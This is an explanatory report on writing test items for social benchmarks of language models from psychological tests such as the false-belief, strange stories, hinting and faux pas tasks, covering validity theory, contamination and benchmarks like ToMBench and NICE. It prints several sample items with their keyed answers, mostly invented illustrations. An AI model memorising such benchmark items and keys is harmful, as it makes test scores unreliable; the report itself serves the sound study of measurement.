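# How test items for social benchmarks of language models are written from psychological tests and earlier datasets

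## What social benchmarks test and where their items come from

A social benchmark is a standardised set of questions for measuring how well a language model handles situations that involve people. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and this training enables it to answer questions about a story. Some benchmarks cover beliefs, such as whether a character in a story is mistaken about something. Others cover hints, emotions, or the norms that make a remark polite or rude. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes benchmarks in general as quantitative tests with standardised questions, each with one correct response, the "ground truth".

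Much of the work on social benchmarks concerns theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, wishes, intentions and feelings to others and to reason from them. Theory of mind is a construct, meaning an ability or trait that a test is meant to measure. Nobody can observe a construct directly, so test writers devise situations in which someone with the ability would answer one way and someone without it would probably answer another, and then infer the ability from the answers.

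### The parts of an item

One scored unit of a test is an item. In an invented example, Nadia is walking towards a closed door with a heavy tray of glasses. Omar is standing next to the door. Nadia says to him, "I seem to have run out of hands." That is the scenario. The question is what Nadia means, and the respondent chooses among four answers:

- Nadia wants Omar to open the door.
- Nadia has injured her hands.
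- Nadia is proud of how much she can carry.
- Nadia wants Omar to fetch more glasses.

The answer about the door is the key, or correct answer. The others are distractors, wrong answers meant to seem plausible. A good distractor reveals a particular mistake. Someone who chooses the injured hands has misread a figure of speech, while someone who chooses the extra glasses has noticed that Nadia is making a request but picked the wrong one. If the distractors are silly, a model can find the key by elimination, and the item tests little of its ability to understand hints.

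An answer key can also be a set of ratings. *Humanizing LLMs* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of psychological measurement in language models, describes SECEU, a test of emotional understanding in which the respondent divides ten points among four emotions that a situation might provoke. The scoring compares the answer with the consensus of 541 university students. For a related benchmark, EQ-Bench, experts chose the reference ratings. In many psychological tests, people respond in their own words and an examiner marks the response against a scoring guide, which serves as the key. A developer who turns such a test into multiple choice has to invent the wrong answer options.

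### Four tests that developers often borrow

The best-known test is the false-belief task. In *Beliefs about Beliefs*, Wimmer and Perner (1983) studied when children understand that another person can be wrong about the world. An item modelled on theirs might read: "Lena leaves her umbrella in the hall cupboard and goes out. While she is away, her father moves it to the car. Where will Lena look for it when she comes back?" The correct answer is the cupboard, but a child who keeps track only of the umbrella will choose the car. Lena's belief has to be false because, if the umbrella had stayed in the cupboard, a child who ignored her beliefs would still answer correctly.

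Wimmer and Perner showed children two such sketches. None of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the correct place in both, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds. When four- to six-year-olds made an error, they had forgotten the object's first location in only about 20% of cases, so forgetting explains few of their errors.

The best-known version has two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a ball in one place and leaves, and Anne moves it. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, trace this format to a 1985 autism study by Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, in which 80% of the autistic participants failed to attribute a false belief. Eddy's (2019) review of such tests in *What Do You Have in Mind?* includes a control question about where the ball really is, which separates children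 who misjudge Sally's belief from children who have lost track of the ball.

The remaining 20% passed but still had serious difficulties in social life. In *An Advanced Test of Theory of Mind*, Happé (1994) considered whether they had found a way to solve the task without reasoning about minds, perhaps one that worked only because the task spells out who saw what. The same suspicion now applies to language models that pass. Happé tried to make such strategies harder to use by writing the strange stories. There are 24 of them, two for each of twelve types, including white lies, sarcasm, persuasion, forgetting and double bluff. In each story, a character says something that is not literally true.

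Suppose Ida's grandfather gives her a jumper two sizes too small, and she tells him it fits perfectly. The examiner asks "Was it true, what Ida said?" to check comprehension, and then "Why did she say that?" Happé marked the second answer as correct or incorrect, and separately as referring to mental or physical states. "She didn't want to hurt his feelings" is a correct mental-state answer. "She was joking" also refers to a mental state, but it is incorrect because it does not fit the story. In *Revisiting the Strange Stories*, White, Hill and colleagues (2009) instead gave 0, 1 or 2 points depending on how complete the answer was. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) applied this graded scale to language models in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*.

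Happé also included six control stories about physical events, but they were too easy. Every participant scored at least five out of six, so researchers could not use them to tell whether a low score on the strange stories came from trouble understanding minds or trouble following complicated stories. White and colleagues later used control stories that were closer in difficulty to the mental ones.

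Corcoran, Mercer and Frith (1995) devised the hinting task in *Schizophrenia, Symptomatology and Social Inference* to test whether certain psychotic symptoms reflect difficulty understanding other people's mental states. Each of its ten short stories ends with a hint like Nadia's remark about her hands, but there are no answer options. A participant who explains the hint correctly earns 2 points. If the explanation is wrong, the examiner adds a plainer hint (Nadia might say, "That door won't open itself"), and a correct answer then earns 1 point. Total scores range from 0 to 20.

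Scores on a test depend on the scoring key as well as the items. In *Measuring mentalizing*, Klein, Springfield and colleagues (2020) scored the recorded answers of more than 700 people, both patients and healthy volunteers, under two sets of criteria. In one of the stories, Patsy gets off a train with three heavy suitcases and complains to John, who is behind her, that the suitcases are a nuisance. The original criteria give full credit to any answer to the effect that Patsy would like help, while the stricter criteria require the participant to say that she wants John to help. The same answers received lower average scores and fewer perfect scores under the stricter criteria.

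In the faux pas test, a character says something hurtful without realising it. For example, Elin has made soup for an office lunch and set it out before anyone else arrives. Ravi tries it and tells her, "Don't bother with the soup, it tastes like dishwater." The reader has to understand that Elin will feel hurt and that Ravi does not know she made the soup. Baron-Cohen, O'Riordan and colleagues (1999) developed the *Faux Pas Recognition Test (Child Version)* for children, including children with Asperger syndrome. It has ten stories of this kind and ten control stories with no faux pas. Stone and Baron-Cohen (1998) adapted the idea for adults in the *Faux Pas Recognition Test (Adult Version)*. In the form that Strachan and colleagues describe, four questions follow each faux pas story: whether anyone said something they should not have, what it was, a factual question about the story, and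 whether the speaker knew the relevant fact. Under the original criteria, participants get credit for an item only if they answer all four correctly.

### Ability tests and self-report inventories

All four of these are ability tests. Psychologists also use self-report inventories, on which respondents rate statements about themselves and there are no correct answers. The Big Five Inventory, a common personality questionnaire, has 44 statements. Respondents mark their agreement with each from 1 to 5, and the average over the relevant statements gives a score for each of five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Someone who gives a 2 to "I enjoy meeting strangers" is describing themselves as reserved.

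Researchers give language models both self-report tests and ability tests, and a test's format does not reliably show which kind it is. Dong and colleagues describe the Machine Personality Inventory as a suite of multiple-choice questions, but its options run from "Very Accurate" to "Very Inaccurate" and none of them is right. SECEU consists of ratings, but it is an ability test because there is a reference answer to compare them with. A high extraversion score records how a model describes itself and is not evidence that the model can, for example, tell whether a guest at a party is bored. The survey by Dong and colleagues also covers work in which such self-descriptions did not match the model's behaviour on other kinds of question.

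### Why developers start from existing tests

Adapting an existing test saves a developer a good deal of work compared with writing every item from scratch. The false-belief task, for example, is a paradigm, a reusable procedure for making many items. Someone moves an object while another person isn't watching, and the correct answer follows from who saw what. A writer can replace an umbrella with a passport and a cupboard with a suitcase and still be fairly sure of the right answer.

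Existing tests also come with a body of theory and with human results to which a model's score can be compared. Kouwenhoven and colleagues cite reports that people's results on false-belief tests are stable on retesting and correlate with abilities such as detecting lies and understanding non-literal language, though psychologists still disagree about what it takes to pass one.

These advantages are smaller than they look. The human results come from the original items and conditions, such as a four-year-old watching a puppet show, so Strachan and colleagues collected new answers from 1,907 people for their comparison with models. Many of the tests are also easy for healthy adults, because they were designed to detect difficulties in children or patients. Klein and colleagues report that 57% of the participants in one treatment study scored at least 17 out of 20 on the hinting task before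 treatment began, which leaves too little range to distinguish good respondents from excellent ones.

### A model as a test-taker

Eddy notes that the hinting task has several versions, partly because patients who take it twice may improve through practice. A patient who returns after a month remembers some stories and perhaps their own answers, but a language model's training text may include the test, the scoring manual and many papers that explain why each answer is right.

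All of this material is easy to find. The child version of the faux pas test is online with its scoring instructions, and the Autism Research Centre's *Faux Pas Test (Child)* page has downloads in English, Arabic, Spanish, French and Italian. White and colleagues print their stories and scoring schemes in an appendix. Outsiders usually cannot check whether a model was trained on any of it, because developers release little information about most models, as Kouwenhoven and colleagues observe.

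Apart from memory, models and people may differ in whether they have to set aside a perspective of their own. A child who takes the false-belief task has seen where the object really is and has to ignore that knowledge to answer from Sally's point of view. Strachan and colleagues suggest that this may not be difficult for a system that has no perspective of its own. If they are right, the same item could be hard for a child and easy for a model for reasons unrelated to how well either understands beliefs.

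### Reuse, adapt or write new

Contamination is the presence of test items, their answers or close copies in a model's training data. For example, if the training text included the appendix by White and colleagues, a model could get full marks on one of the strange stories by reproducing the scoring scheme. The score would then be little evidence of how the model would handle a white lie that wasn't in its training data.

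Construct drift is an item's movement away from the construct it was meant to measure as people adapt, expand, translate or revise it. The faux pas test shows how easily this can happen. Strachan and colleagues left out the control stories, so every story contained a faux pas, and their main analysis counted only the final question, which asks whether the speaker knew the relevant fact. They ignored the opening question because some human participants understood the story but answered "no" to avoid blaming a speaker who had forgotten something. But the correct answer to the final question is always "no", so a respondent who always assumes ignorance would get full marks without understanding the story. Strachan and colleagues ran a further experiment to check for this.

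An item writer has three choices, which carry these risks to different degrees. Reusing a published item keeps its wording and answer key, and the human results still apply if the conditions are similar, but it carries the greatest risk of contamination.

An adapted item keeps the logic of an existing test or dataset but changes its content, format or scoring. Strachan and colleagues wrote six extra hinting stories and five extra faux pas stories, which they call novel, though each follows the structure of the originals. Keller and Eisenmann report that, for another study of false beliefs, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty stories by hand. New wording makes it harder for a model to succeed by recalling a text, but a model may still recognise the pattern. Strachan and colleagues consider this a particular weakness of false-belief and faux pas items because their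 structure is so regular. Adaptation can also change how hard an item is. Human participants in Strachan and colleagues' study found the new hinting and faux pas stories slightly easier than the old ones.

The remaining option is to write an item from a definition of the construct, without modelling it on an existing item. If the definition of emotional understanding includes recognising mixed feelings, for example, the writer might invent a situation involving a father at his daughter's wedding. This approach gives the writer the most freedom but the least existing evidence to rely on, so the writer has to justify the answer key and collect human answers from the beginning. In practice, adapting items and writing new ones overlap. The dataset for ToMBench, a theory-of-mind benchmark from 2024, was built from scratch to avoid contamination, but anyone who writes a false-belief story today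 is following a design from 1983.

Newly written items can also end up in training data after publication. Strachan and colleagues, for example, have posted the full text of their items in an open repository, along with every response and its score.

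## What measurement theory requires of an item

A developer who writes an item has to justify inferring from a model's right answer that the model understands something about people. Test theorists call the strength of that justification validity. Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of the interpretation of a score, not of the test. For example, a perfect score on ten false-belief stories may be good evidence that a model can follow such stories but poor evidence that it could tell when a colleague is upset.

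This section uses an invented item as an example. Marta has practised all year for a place in the city orchestra, but the place goes to her flatmate Jonas. That evening Jonas's friends come round to celebrate. Marta smiles, pours the drinks and tells Jonas she is thrilled for him. When everyone has gone, she pushes her violin to the back of the wardrobe. How did Marta feel while she was pouring the drinks?

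- Disappointed that she did not get the place.
- Thrilled that Jonas got it.
- Nervous about an audition the next day.
- Annoyed that the guests were so noisy.

The key is disappointment, and the item is meant to measure the understanding that people may hide their emotions.

### A network of expected relations

An employer can check a typing test against the pages a typist produces, but nothing comparable exists for anxiety or the understanding of hidden emotions. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed a way to validate tests of such attributes. They argued that a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, the set of regularities that connect it to other constructs and to things researchers can observe. Researchers use this network to predict how test scores will relate to other measures, including which ones they should be unrelated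 to, and then collect data to check the predictions.

Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one.) The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might equally measure academic ambition. Cronbach and Meehl then suppose that scores also correlate 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by the students' fraternity brothers, but negligibly with social class and vocational aims. Ambition would not produce that pattern, so anxiety becomes the better explanation. Researchers adopt it provisionally, because later results could still overturn it.

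For Marta's item, the network might predict that people who answer correctly also tend to recognise hidden fear or delight in other stories, that older children do better than younger ones, and that knowing about orchestras makes little difference. It also predicts how answers should change if the story changes. If Marta had never applied and had spent the year coaching Jonas for his audition, the correct answer would be "thrilled", and a respondent who still chose "disappointed" would probably not be reasoning from Marta's motives.

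Cronbach and Meehl describe a social test that failed this sort of scrutiny. In several early studies of "empathy", a judge briefly observed someone and then predicted that person's answers to a questionnaire. A mathematical analysis showed that the scores depended on how the judge perceived people in general, so a high score was not evidence of skill in reading a particular person. A language model could similarly answer Marta's item correctly because it has learned that people who lose in stories are usually disappointed.

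The approach works only if the developer states the network clearly enough for others to accept or reject it. If one researcher takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another includes suppressed hostility, the same data can persuade one that a test is valid and the other that it is not. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack writes that few psychologists do the work Cronbach and Meehl recommended, and concludes that the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown. A benchmark developer therefore can't assume that a well-known test for people has been shown to be valid.

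### Too narrow or too broad

Messick describes two ways in which a score can misrepresent a construct, and holds that every assessment has both problems to some degree. One is construct underrepresentation, in which a test leaves out important parts of the construct. Twenty stories about people who smile to hide disappointment would underrepresent the understanding of hidden emotions, because people also hide fear, boredom and joy. The gap would be much larger if the developer called the result a theory-of-mind score.

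Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores caused by something other than the construct. It can make an item too hard. If Marta's story depended on how orchestras rank candidates after a blind audition, some respondents would fail because they lacked musical knowledge. It can also make an item too easy, as when the correct option is always the longest or "pick the opposite of what the character says" works in every story. One of Messick's examples is a reading test whose passage some test-takers already know well, which is the same problem as contamination in a language model.

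People often disagree about what counts as irrelevant. Messick points out that skill in communicating mathematical ideas may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs to the wider ability that American maths teachers call "mathematical power". Marta's item depends on the custom that a runner-up congratulates the winner. A test of everyday social understanding can properly require familiarity with this custom, but in a test meant only for reasoning about hidden feelings, the requirement puts respondents from places with other customs at a disadvantage.

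Reducing one of the two threats can also increase the other. The violin in the wardrobe is a strong clue, and a model might match it to "disappointed" without considering anything else in the story. Deleting the clue would prevent that shortcut, but it would also weaken the case for the keyed answer, since Marta might then really be thrilled.

### From an answer to a claim about behaviour

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, treats validation as checking an argument. Someone who uses a score makes a series of inferences, each with its own assumptions, and has to support all of them.

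Scoring is the inference from a response to a number. Giving a model one point for "disappointed" assumes that the answer key is right and that the software has read the model's answer correctly. Generalisation is the inference from the items in the test to all the items that could have been in it. A model that gets 18 of 20 stories right should do about as well on another 20, but this is plausible only if the stories vary in the ways that matter. Extrapolation is the inference from test performance to behaviour elsewhere, such as noticing that a user who types "I'm fine, honestly" is not fine.

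Each inference calls for different evidence. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on medical and other training tests, lists studies of item wording and scoring options as evidence for scoring. For generalisation, it lists a sampling plan, the number of items and the consistency of scores across them. For extrapolation, it lists the authenticity of the test's setting. Careful item writing mostly supports scoring and generalisation. It does little for extrapolation, because Marta's story states every relevant fact in four sentences and the answer options provide a list of possible feelings that nobody would give in a conversation.

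### Turning a definition into an item specification

A developer can build much of this reasoning into a specification written before the scenario. The specification starts by tying each question to one named skill. Hutchins and Prelock did this in their Theory of Mind Task Battery for children, which has 15 questions in nine tasks. According to *Psychometric Properties of the Theory of Mind Task Battery (French Version)*, question 7 is about inferring an emotion from a desire, question 10 is about a false belief, and question 15 is about a second-order false belief (a mistaken belief about what someone else believes).

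A full specification also tells the writer what the scenario must and must not contain. One for Marta's item might look like this:

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Facet | Recognising that a character feels one emotion and displays another |
| Evidence the scenario must contain | A cause for the felt emotion, a display that differs from it, and a reason to hide the feeling |
| Permitted distractors | The displayed emotion; an emotion that suits the setting but has no cause in the story |
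| Exclusions | Words that name the hidden emotion; specialist knowledge; stories in which the character plausibly feels both emotions |

Stating what a construct excludes is especially useful when people disagree about its definition. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, recommends doing so, for example by stating that repeating memorised answers is not reasoning.

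The item about Marta breaks the last exclusion in the table. She could be both disappointed for herself and thrilled for her flatmate, so a respondent who chose "thrilled" could fairly complain. The writer could fix this by giving the place to a rival whom Marta dislikes, so that her congratulations are more clearly a matter of politeness. Changing the question to "What was Marta hiding?" would be a worse repair, because it would reveal that she was hiding something, which the item was supposed to test.

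Some requirements apply to the whole set of items. If every character hides a feeling, a respondent can get full marks by always rejecting the displayed emotion, much as one can pass the last question of the faux pas test by always answering "no". The set therefore also needs stories in which the displayed emotion is genuine. The version in which Marta coached Jonas would serve as a matched variant, which changes one relevant feature and keeps the rest the same.

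### ATOMS, a map of theory-of-mind abilities

A developer needs a list of facets to decide which ones a test should cover. Several benchmark projects, including ToMBench, have used the list in *Systematic Review and Inventory of Theory of Mind Measures for Young Children* (Beaudoin, Leblanc and colleagues, 2020) as a blueprint. The review found 220 measures in 830 studies and sorted them by what each required of a child. The resulting classification, Abilities in Theory of Mind Space (ATOMS), has seven categories and 39 sub-abilities.

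| Category | Sub-abilities | Example of what a child must understand | Share of studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 8 | People may hide what they feel | 23.9% |
| Desires | 4 | Two people may want different things | 21.4% |
| Intentions | 5 | The same act can have different intentions behind it | 4.3% |
| Percepts | 4 | Someone else may see things differently | 11.7% |
| Knowledge | 4 | A person who has not looked may not know | 19.6% |
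| Beliefs | 7 | A person who missed a change may be mistaken | 75.5% |
| Non-literal communication | 7 | A white lie can spare someone's feelings | 3.6% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many studies used several measures. Three of the 39 entries are for measures that combine several abilities within a category, which leaves 36 specific ones.

The last column shows that some abilities are underrepresented across the whole field. Three quarters of the studies tested beliefs, and fewer than one in twenty tested intentions or non-literal communication. A benchmark assembled from popular tests would have the same imbalance, but a developer who works from the map can decide how many items each ability should get. Marta's item belongs under hidden emotions, for which Beaudoin and colleagues found four measures.

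ATOMS has limits as a blueprint for testing language models because it classifies tests given to children under six. It has no entry for hints, so an item like the one about Nadia and her tray has no obvious place in it. Beaudoin and colleagues also put each measure under a single heading, even when it draws on several abilities. In one task, someone secretly empties a can of a character's favourite drink and refills it with one the character dislikes, and the child predicts how the character will feel on seeing the can. They list this task under beliefs, although the child must also reason about desires and emotions.

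The boundary of the construct is uncertain too. Beaudoin and colleagues adopted a definition that separates theory of mind from the ability to associate situations with feelings, such as a funeral with sadness. Yet the first emotion entry on their map is the ability to infer the feelings that a situation typically causes. An item writer can avoid this problem by giving a character an unusual reaction, provided the story explains the reaction.

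A measure's inclusion on the map doesn't show that it is good. Beaudoin and colleagues found information for only 18 of the 220 measures on whether scores stay stable when a child retakes the test. Researchers had demonstrated a link between scores and a measure of social ability for only ten of the 220.

### The Theory Trace Card

A blueprint is of little use to readers who see only a benchmark's name and scores. In *Theory Trace Card* (January 2026), Karimi-Malekabadi, Abdurahman and colleagues argue that many social benchmarks never state a theory of the ability they test, so readers mistake a narrow score for a broad one.

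One of their examples is theory of mind. Psychologists commonly divide it into a cognitive part, which is reasoning about beliefs, intentions and knowledge, and an affective part, which is understanding emotions and social motives. False-belief items test only the cognitive part. A model could therefore get all of them right without its developers learning anything about how it would handle Marta's story.

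They make a similar case about empathy. Several benchmarks credit a model with empathy if it identifies a user's emotion or replies in a matching tone. Many psychologists distinguish recognising an emotion from empathic concern, which is the motivation to help, and from personal distress, which is self-focused anxiety. A system might correctly label a user as anxious and still reply in a way that makes things worse. Beaudoin and colleagues also separate theory of mind from empathy, but define empathy as feeling another person's emotion while knowing that it is the other person's. A benchmark with "empathy" in its name could refer to at least three different things.

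As a remedy, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues propose a short four-part form that a developer publishes with the benchmark. The developer names the theory and its components, lists the components that the items test, describes the task and its scoring, and states what the scores can and cannot support. In a worked example, the form for an imaginary empathy test lists four components: sharing an emotion, distinguishing oneself from others, taking another's perspective and regulating emotion. The task is to choose an emotion label for a short description of someone's situation. The form marks only perspective-taking as tested and lists the other three as untested under its limitations.

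They also completed cards for existing benchmarks. One covers a 2024 study by Kosinski, who gave models false-belief stories and closely matched stories in which the character's belief was true. A model got credit for a scenario only if it answered every question about it correctly. Even with that strict scoring, the card limits the conclusion to belief-tracking in short written stories.

Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues support the card with argument and examples, but they report no experiment on whether readers who have one interpret scores more carefully. They acknowledge that two people may fill in the same card differently and that a written assumption may still be false. In their empathy example, for instance, they treat labelling an emotion from a situation as perspective-taking, but under the definition that Beaudoin and colleagues adopted, some of that labelling would be mere association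 between situations and feelings.

### Asking experts whether an item is relevant

Before testing anyone, a developer can ask experts whether each item fits the definition. Developers often summarise these judgements with the content validity index, the share of experts who rate an item relevant. In *Development and validation of a skin health knowledge, attitudes, and behaviors questionnaire*, for example, 13 experts rated each item from 1 (not relevant) to 4 (highly relevant). Ratings of 3 and 4 counted as relevant, and an item needed an index of at least 0.78.

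If four of five experts rate Marta's item relevant, its index is 4/5 = 0.80. But some agreement would occur even if the experts were guessing. *Is the CVI an acceptable indicator of content validity?* (2007) identifies this as a weakness of the index and corrects for it with a modified form of kappa, a statistic for agreement beyond chance. The calculation imagines that each expert tosses a coin. With N experts, of whom A say "relevant", the probability of getting exactly that number by chance is

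P = N! / (A! × (N − A)!) × 0.5^N

For five experts and four votes, there are five ways to choose the one who disagrees, and each pattern of votes has a probability of 1/32. P is therefore 5/32, or about 0.156. The corrected value is

K = (index − P) / (1 − P) = (0.80 − 0.156) / (1 − 0.156) ≈ 0.76

The correction matters most for small panels. If eight of ten experts approve an item, the index is again 0.80, but P falls to about 0.04 and the corrected value is about 0.79. If three of five approve it, the index is 0.60 and the corrected value is only about 0.42.

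Neither figure can reveal a mistake that all the experts share. Five specialists in false-belief research might unanimously approve twenty false-belief stories for a test of theory of mind, and every item would score 1.00. Each item would be relevant, but the test would still omit emotions, desires and most other parts of theory of mind. Developers need to ask separately whether the set covers the construct and whether the answer key is right, since a relevant item can still have two defensible answers, as Marta's does.

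### What adapting a test requires

*Guidelines for Translating and Adapting Tests* (second edition, 2017) sets out further duties for developers who adapt an existing test. It is published by the International Test Commission, an association of psychological societies, test publishers and researchers. Adapters should get permission from the rights holder and check that the construct means much the same in the new population. They should involve people who know both languages and cultures, the subject, and the principles of testing. They should show that the instructions and items carry a similar meaning, that the answer format suits the new respondents, and that the adapted test works in a pilot. Anyone who wants to compare scores between the versions needs statistical evidence that the scores are comparable. Adapters should also document what they changed and why.

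Even a perfect translation of Marta's item would produce a different item in a country where a runner-up is expected to admit disappointment openly, because respondents there might reasonably believe that Marta's cheerfulness is sincere. The translators would have to find another situation in which people there hide their feelings. Relevance ratings alone might miss such a problem. For that reason, *Translation, adaptation, and validation of the Self-efficacy in Palliative Care scale (SEPC)*, which covers a Swedish version of a questionnaire for health workers, also used expert ratings of the items' clarity and sensitivity.

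The guidelines concern human populations, but giving a human test to a language model changes the respondents and often the answer format. Bean and colleagues offer a comparable checklist for model benchmarks. Under this checklist, a developer who reuses a dataset should say so, report the original's strengths and weaknesses, explain each modification, and compare performance on the old and new versions. This comparison can reveal construct drift, but a lower score on the new items may also mean that they are free of contamination, harder, or worse written.

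### How existing benchmarks compare

Bean and colleagues examined how often developers follow such principles. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and further screening, done partly by a language model, left 445, which 29 expert reviewers assessed. The benchmarks range from coding to theory of mind, so the results describe general practice rather than social benchmarks in particular.

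Of the articles, 78.2% define what they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. In 61.2% of cases, the developers described the construct as having several parts, which Bean and colleagues say should be measured separately. For their items, 43.3% of benchmarks used new handwritten material, 42.6% reused earlier benchmarks and 31.2% used text generated by language models, and many combined these sources. Conveniently available datasets supplied all the material for 12.3% of benchmarks and part of it for another 27.0%.

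The evidence for the scores was weaker. Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity, and the reviewers counted as evidence a developer's suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better. Human baselines appeared in 32.4% of the articles. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so in most cases readers could not tell whether a small lead was due to chance.

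These percentages depend on judgements about which reviewers often differed. Two people assessed each article in a random sample of 46, and the average agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.52, where 1 is perfect. The figures for contested definitions are therefore less precise than their decimal places suggest, but a figure like 16.0% is low enough that moderate disagreement would not change the overall conclusion much. The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at these conferences.

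### Whether human constructs apply to models

This theory was developed for testing people. Cronbach and Meehl define a construct as "some postulated attribute of people", and the relations in their networks come from studies of people. A critic can object that a language model has no hidden feelings to manage and no childhood in which it learned to read faces, so a test of "understanding hidden emotions" may not measure anything in the model that should be called understanding. Zhan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *The Mutual Promotion of Psychological Measurement and Artificial Intelligence*, warn that current methods of testing AI often suffer from anthropomorphic bias, sensitivity to prompt wording, and weak grounding in psychological theory, which makes their validity questionable.

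They propose developing constructs specifically for AI, such as the stability of a model's reasoning and its ability to adapt across contexts, along with indices of how consistent its outputs are. Consistency is worth measuring because a model that changes its answer when someone renames Marta has no stable ability for the item to measure. But a model can also be consistently wrong, or consistently right through a shortcut, so consistency alone cannot establish what a score means.

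Another reply is to make a smaller claim. The correct answer to Marta's item is a fact about how people feel, and a developer can test whether a model reports such facts reliably without claiming that it reasons as a person does. Cronbach and Meehl allow for this, writing that a construct in the early stages of research may be little more than a summary of behaviours that go together, with no theory of an inner process. But even a summary must support predictions. If models that do well on hidden emotions do no better than others on white lies, the human category that covers both may be a poor way to group models' abilities.

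Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues concede that their card cannot show whether a human construct suits a machine. Cronbach and Meehl suggest how evidence could settle that question. Physicists use "temperature" for both the sun and the air in a room, although they measure the two in entirely different ways, because one theory connects the measurements. Applying "theory of mind" to both people and models would need similar support, so researchers would have to test whether the expected relations also hold among models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) does part of this for 56 benchmarks by examining whether tests of similar abilities agree with one another and tests of different abilities diverge.

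## Items written by hand from definitions and reference tests

A developer with a specification like the one for Marta's item still has to come up with scenarios for it. Outsiders know about this work mostly from papers in which developers describe how they built their own benchmarks. These case histories can show that a procedure was workable, and sometimes what problems came up. But developers rarely build the same benchmark twice by different methods, so the papers can't show that one procedure produces better items than another.

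### How the NICE items came about

Qi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give one of the most detailed accounts in *NICE*, a Chinese-language benchmark of social intelligence (the name stands for norm, interaction, cognition and experience). They first defined the construct by combining eight classical theories of human social intelligence with recent reviews about AI and interviewing ten experts. Sixteen experts then rated whether each proposed component was necessary, relevant and distinct from the others, which gave a content validity index of 0.92. A focus group of five settled the remaining disputes by anonymous vote and merged overlapping dimensions. The final framework has four categories, 11 dimensions and 34 facets. For example, one facet of the communication dimension is staying consistent over several turns of a conversation.

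Qi and colleagues selected 18 benchmarks with formats they could adapt from 42 candidate papers, and added 43 psychological tests and experimental paradigms. They used these as references and did not copy items in bulk. They also did not take scenes from real conversations, because a real scene usually draws on several abilities at once. Researchers could not tell from a wrong answer alone about a family quarrel, for example, whether the model missed the sarcasm, lost track of who owes whom money, or failed to apply the norm that guests stay out of such quarrels.

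Two researchers with seven to eight years' experience in psychology wrote the items. One wrote the scenarios and questions, and the other wrote the candidate responses. Splitting the work this way may have helped them notice facts missing from the scenarios, since the second researcher had to write answers to someone else's scenario, but the paper doesn't test this. Each item has three to six candidate responses in three grades. The best responses fit the situation and its norms, middling ones are partly reasonable, and the worst ignore something important or overstep a boundary. The respondent ranks three responses, one of each grade.

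The researchers adapted existing material where it suited a facet and wrote new items where the existing material was too vague or did not cover the facet. The paper reports 88 adapted and 49 new items, but its figures for the 11 dimensions add up to 91 adapted and 46 new. Either way, about two thirds of the 137 items are adaptations. All 12 items on using emotional information are adapted, while nine of the 12 items are new for each of the dimensions observational imitation, adaptive learning and sociocultural intelligence.

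Twelve evaluators who had written none of the items then reviewed them in three rounds. In the first, two evaluators picked the best and worst response to each item and rated the item from 1 to 5 on validity (whether it measures its facet), reliability (whether the wording is clear and the ranking stable) and neutrality. After revisions, the other ten independently rated the items on the same scales. In the last round, the evaluators who had given an item low scores reviewed its revised version. An item needed at least 3.5 on every criterion to pass, and the writers revised or replaced items until all of them passed.

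This is more checking than most social benchmarks get. But the final ratings are weak evidence of quality, because items had to score well to be kept. Sending a revised item back to its critic shows whether the revision fixed the problem the critic raised, but a new reader would be a harder test, because the critic already knows what the writer intended.

### Benchmarks that start from definitions

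Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) considered the same kind of psychological tests for *ToMBench* but used none of their items. Most of the tests call for open answers that an expert has to mark, which is impractical for thousands of responses. Most also predate language models by years, so the models have probably seen them. The developers trained with psychologists, read the original literature, and wrote 2,860 multiple-choice items in Chinese. They drew situations from social media, including posts in which people described hints they had noticed. They then had GPT-4 translate the items into English and checked the translations by hand.

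ToMBench began with eight established tasks, including the four described at the start of this report. These tasks supplied 2,470 items but covered only 19 of the 31 abilities selected from ATOMS. For the other 12, among them hidden emotions and conflicting desires, ToMBench adds 390 items written from the definitions.

To check the items, one author answered those written by another. The two discussed any disagreements, and a third author joined them if they were still stuck. The reported agreement of 99.4% was measured after these discussions, so it is a poor guide to how often a newcomer would choose the keyed answer. The results of 20 graduate students are more informative. They averaged 85.4% across the eight tasks, with 97.1% on hints but only 70.0% on stories about persuasion. The low persuasion score could mean that these stories are hard for graduate students or that some of the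 keyed answers are debatable.

The best model at the time, a version of GPT-4, averaged 75.3%. It did better than the students on false beliefs. Chen, Wu and colleagues attribute this to the stories, which follow a strict template and have many published examples that a model could learn from.

The models did much worse on items that test an ability none of the eight tasks covers, understanding that nobody can imitate something they know nothing about. In one item, a robot lives on a space station without plants and has no information about them. It sways from side to side and sometimes bends down. The robot can't be imitating sunflowers in the wind, even though its movements suggest them, because it doesn't know about plants. People got 93.3% of these items right, while two versions of GPT-4, both now long out of date, got 26.7% and 3.3% in English.

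Newly written items can also become too easy. *Social-R1* (2026) introduces a harder set, ToMBench_Hard. One of the paper's authors and a psychology graduate student wrote scenarios in which characters have unequal information or conflicting intentions, with subtler distractors. Two annotators from a trained group of ten answered each item independently, and the group revised the items on which they disagreed.

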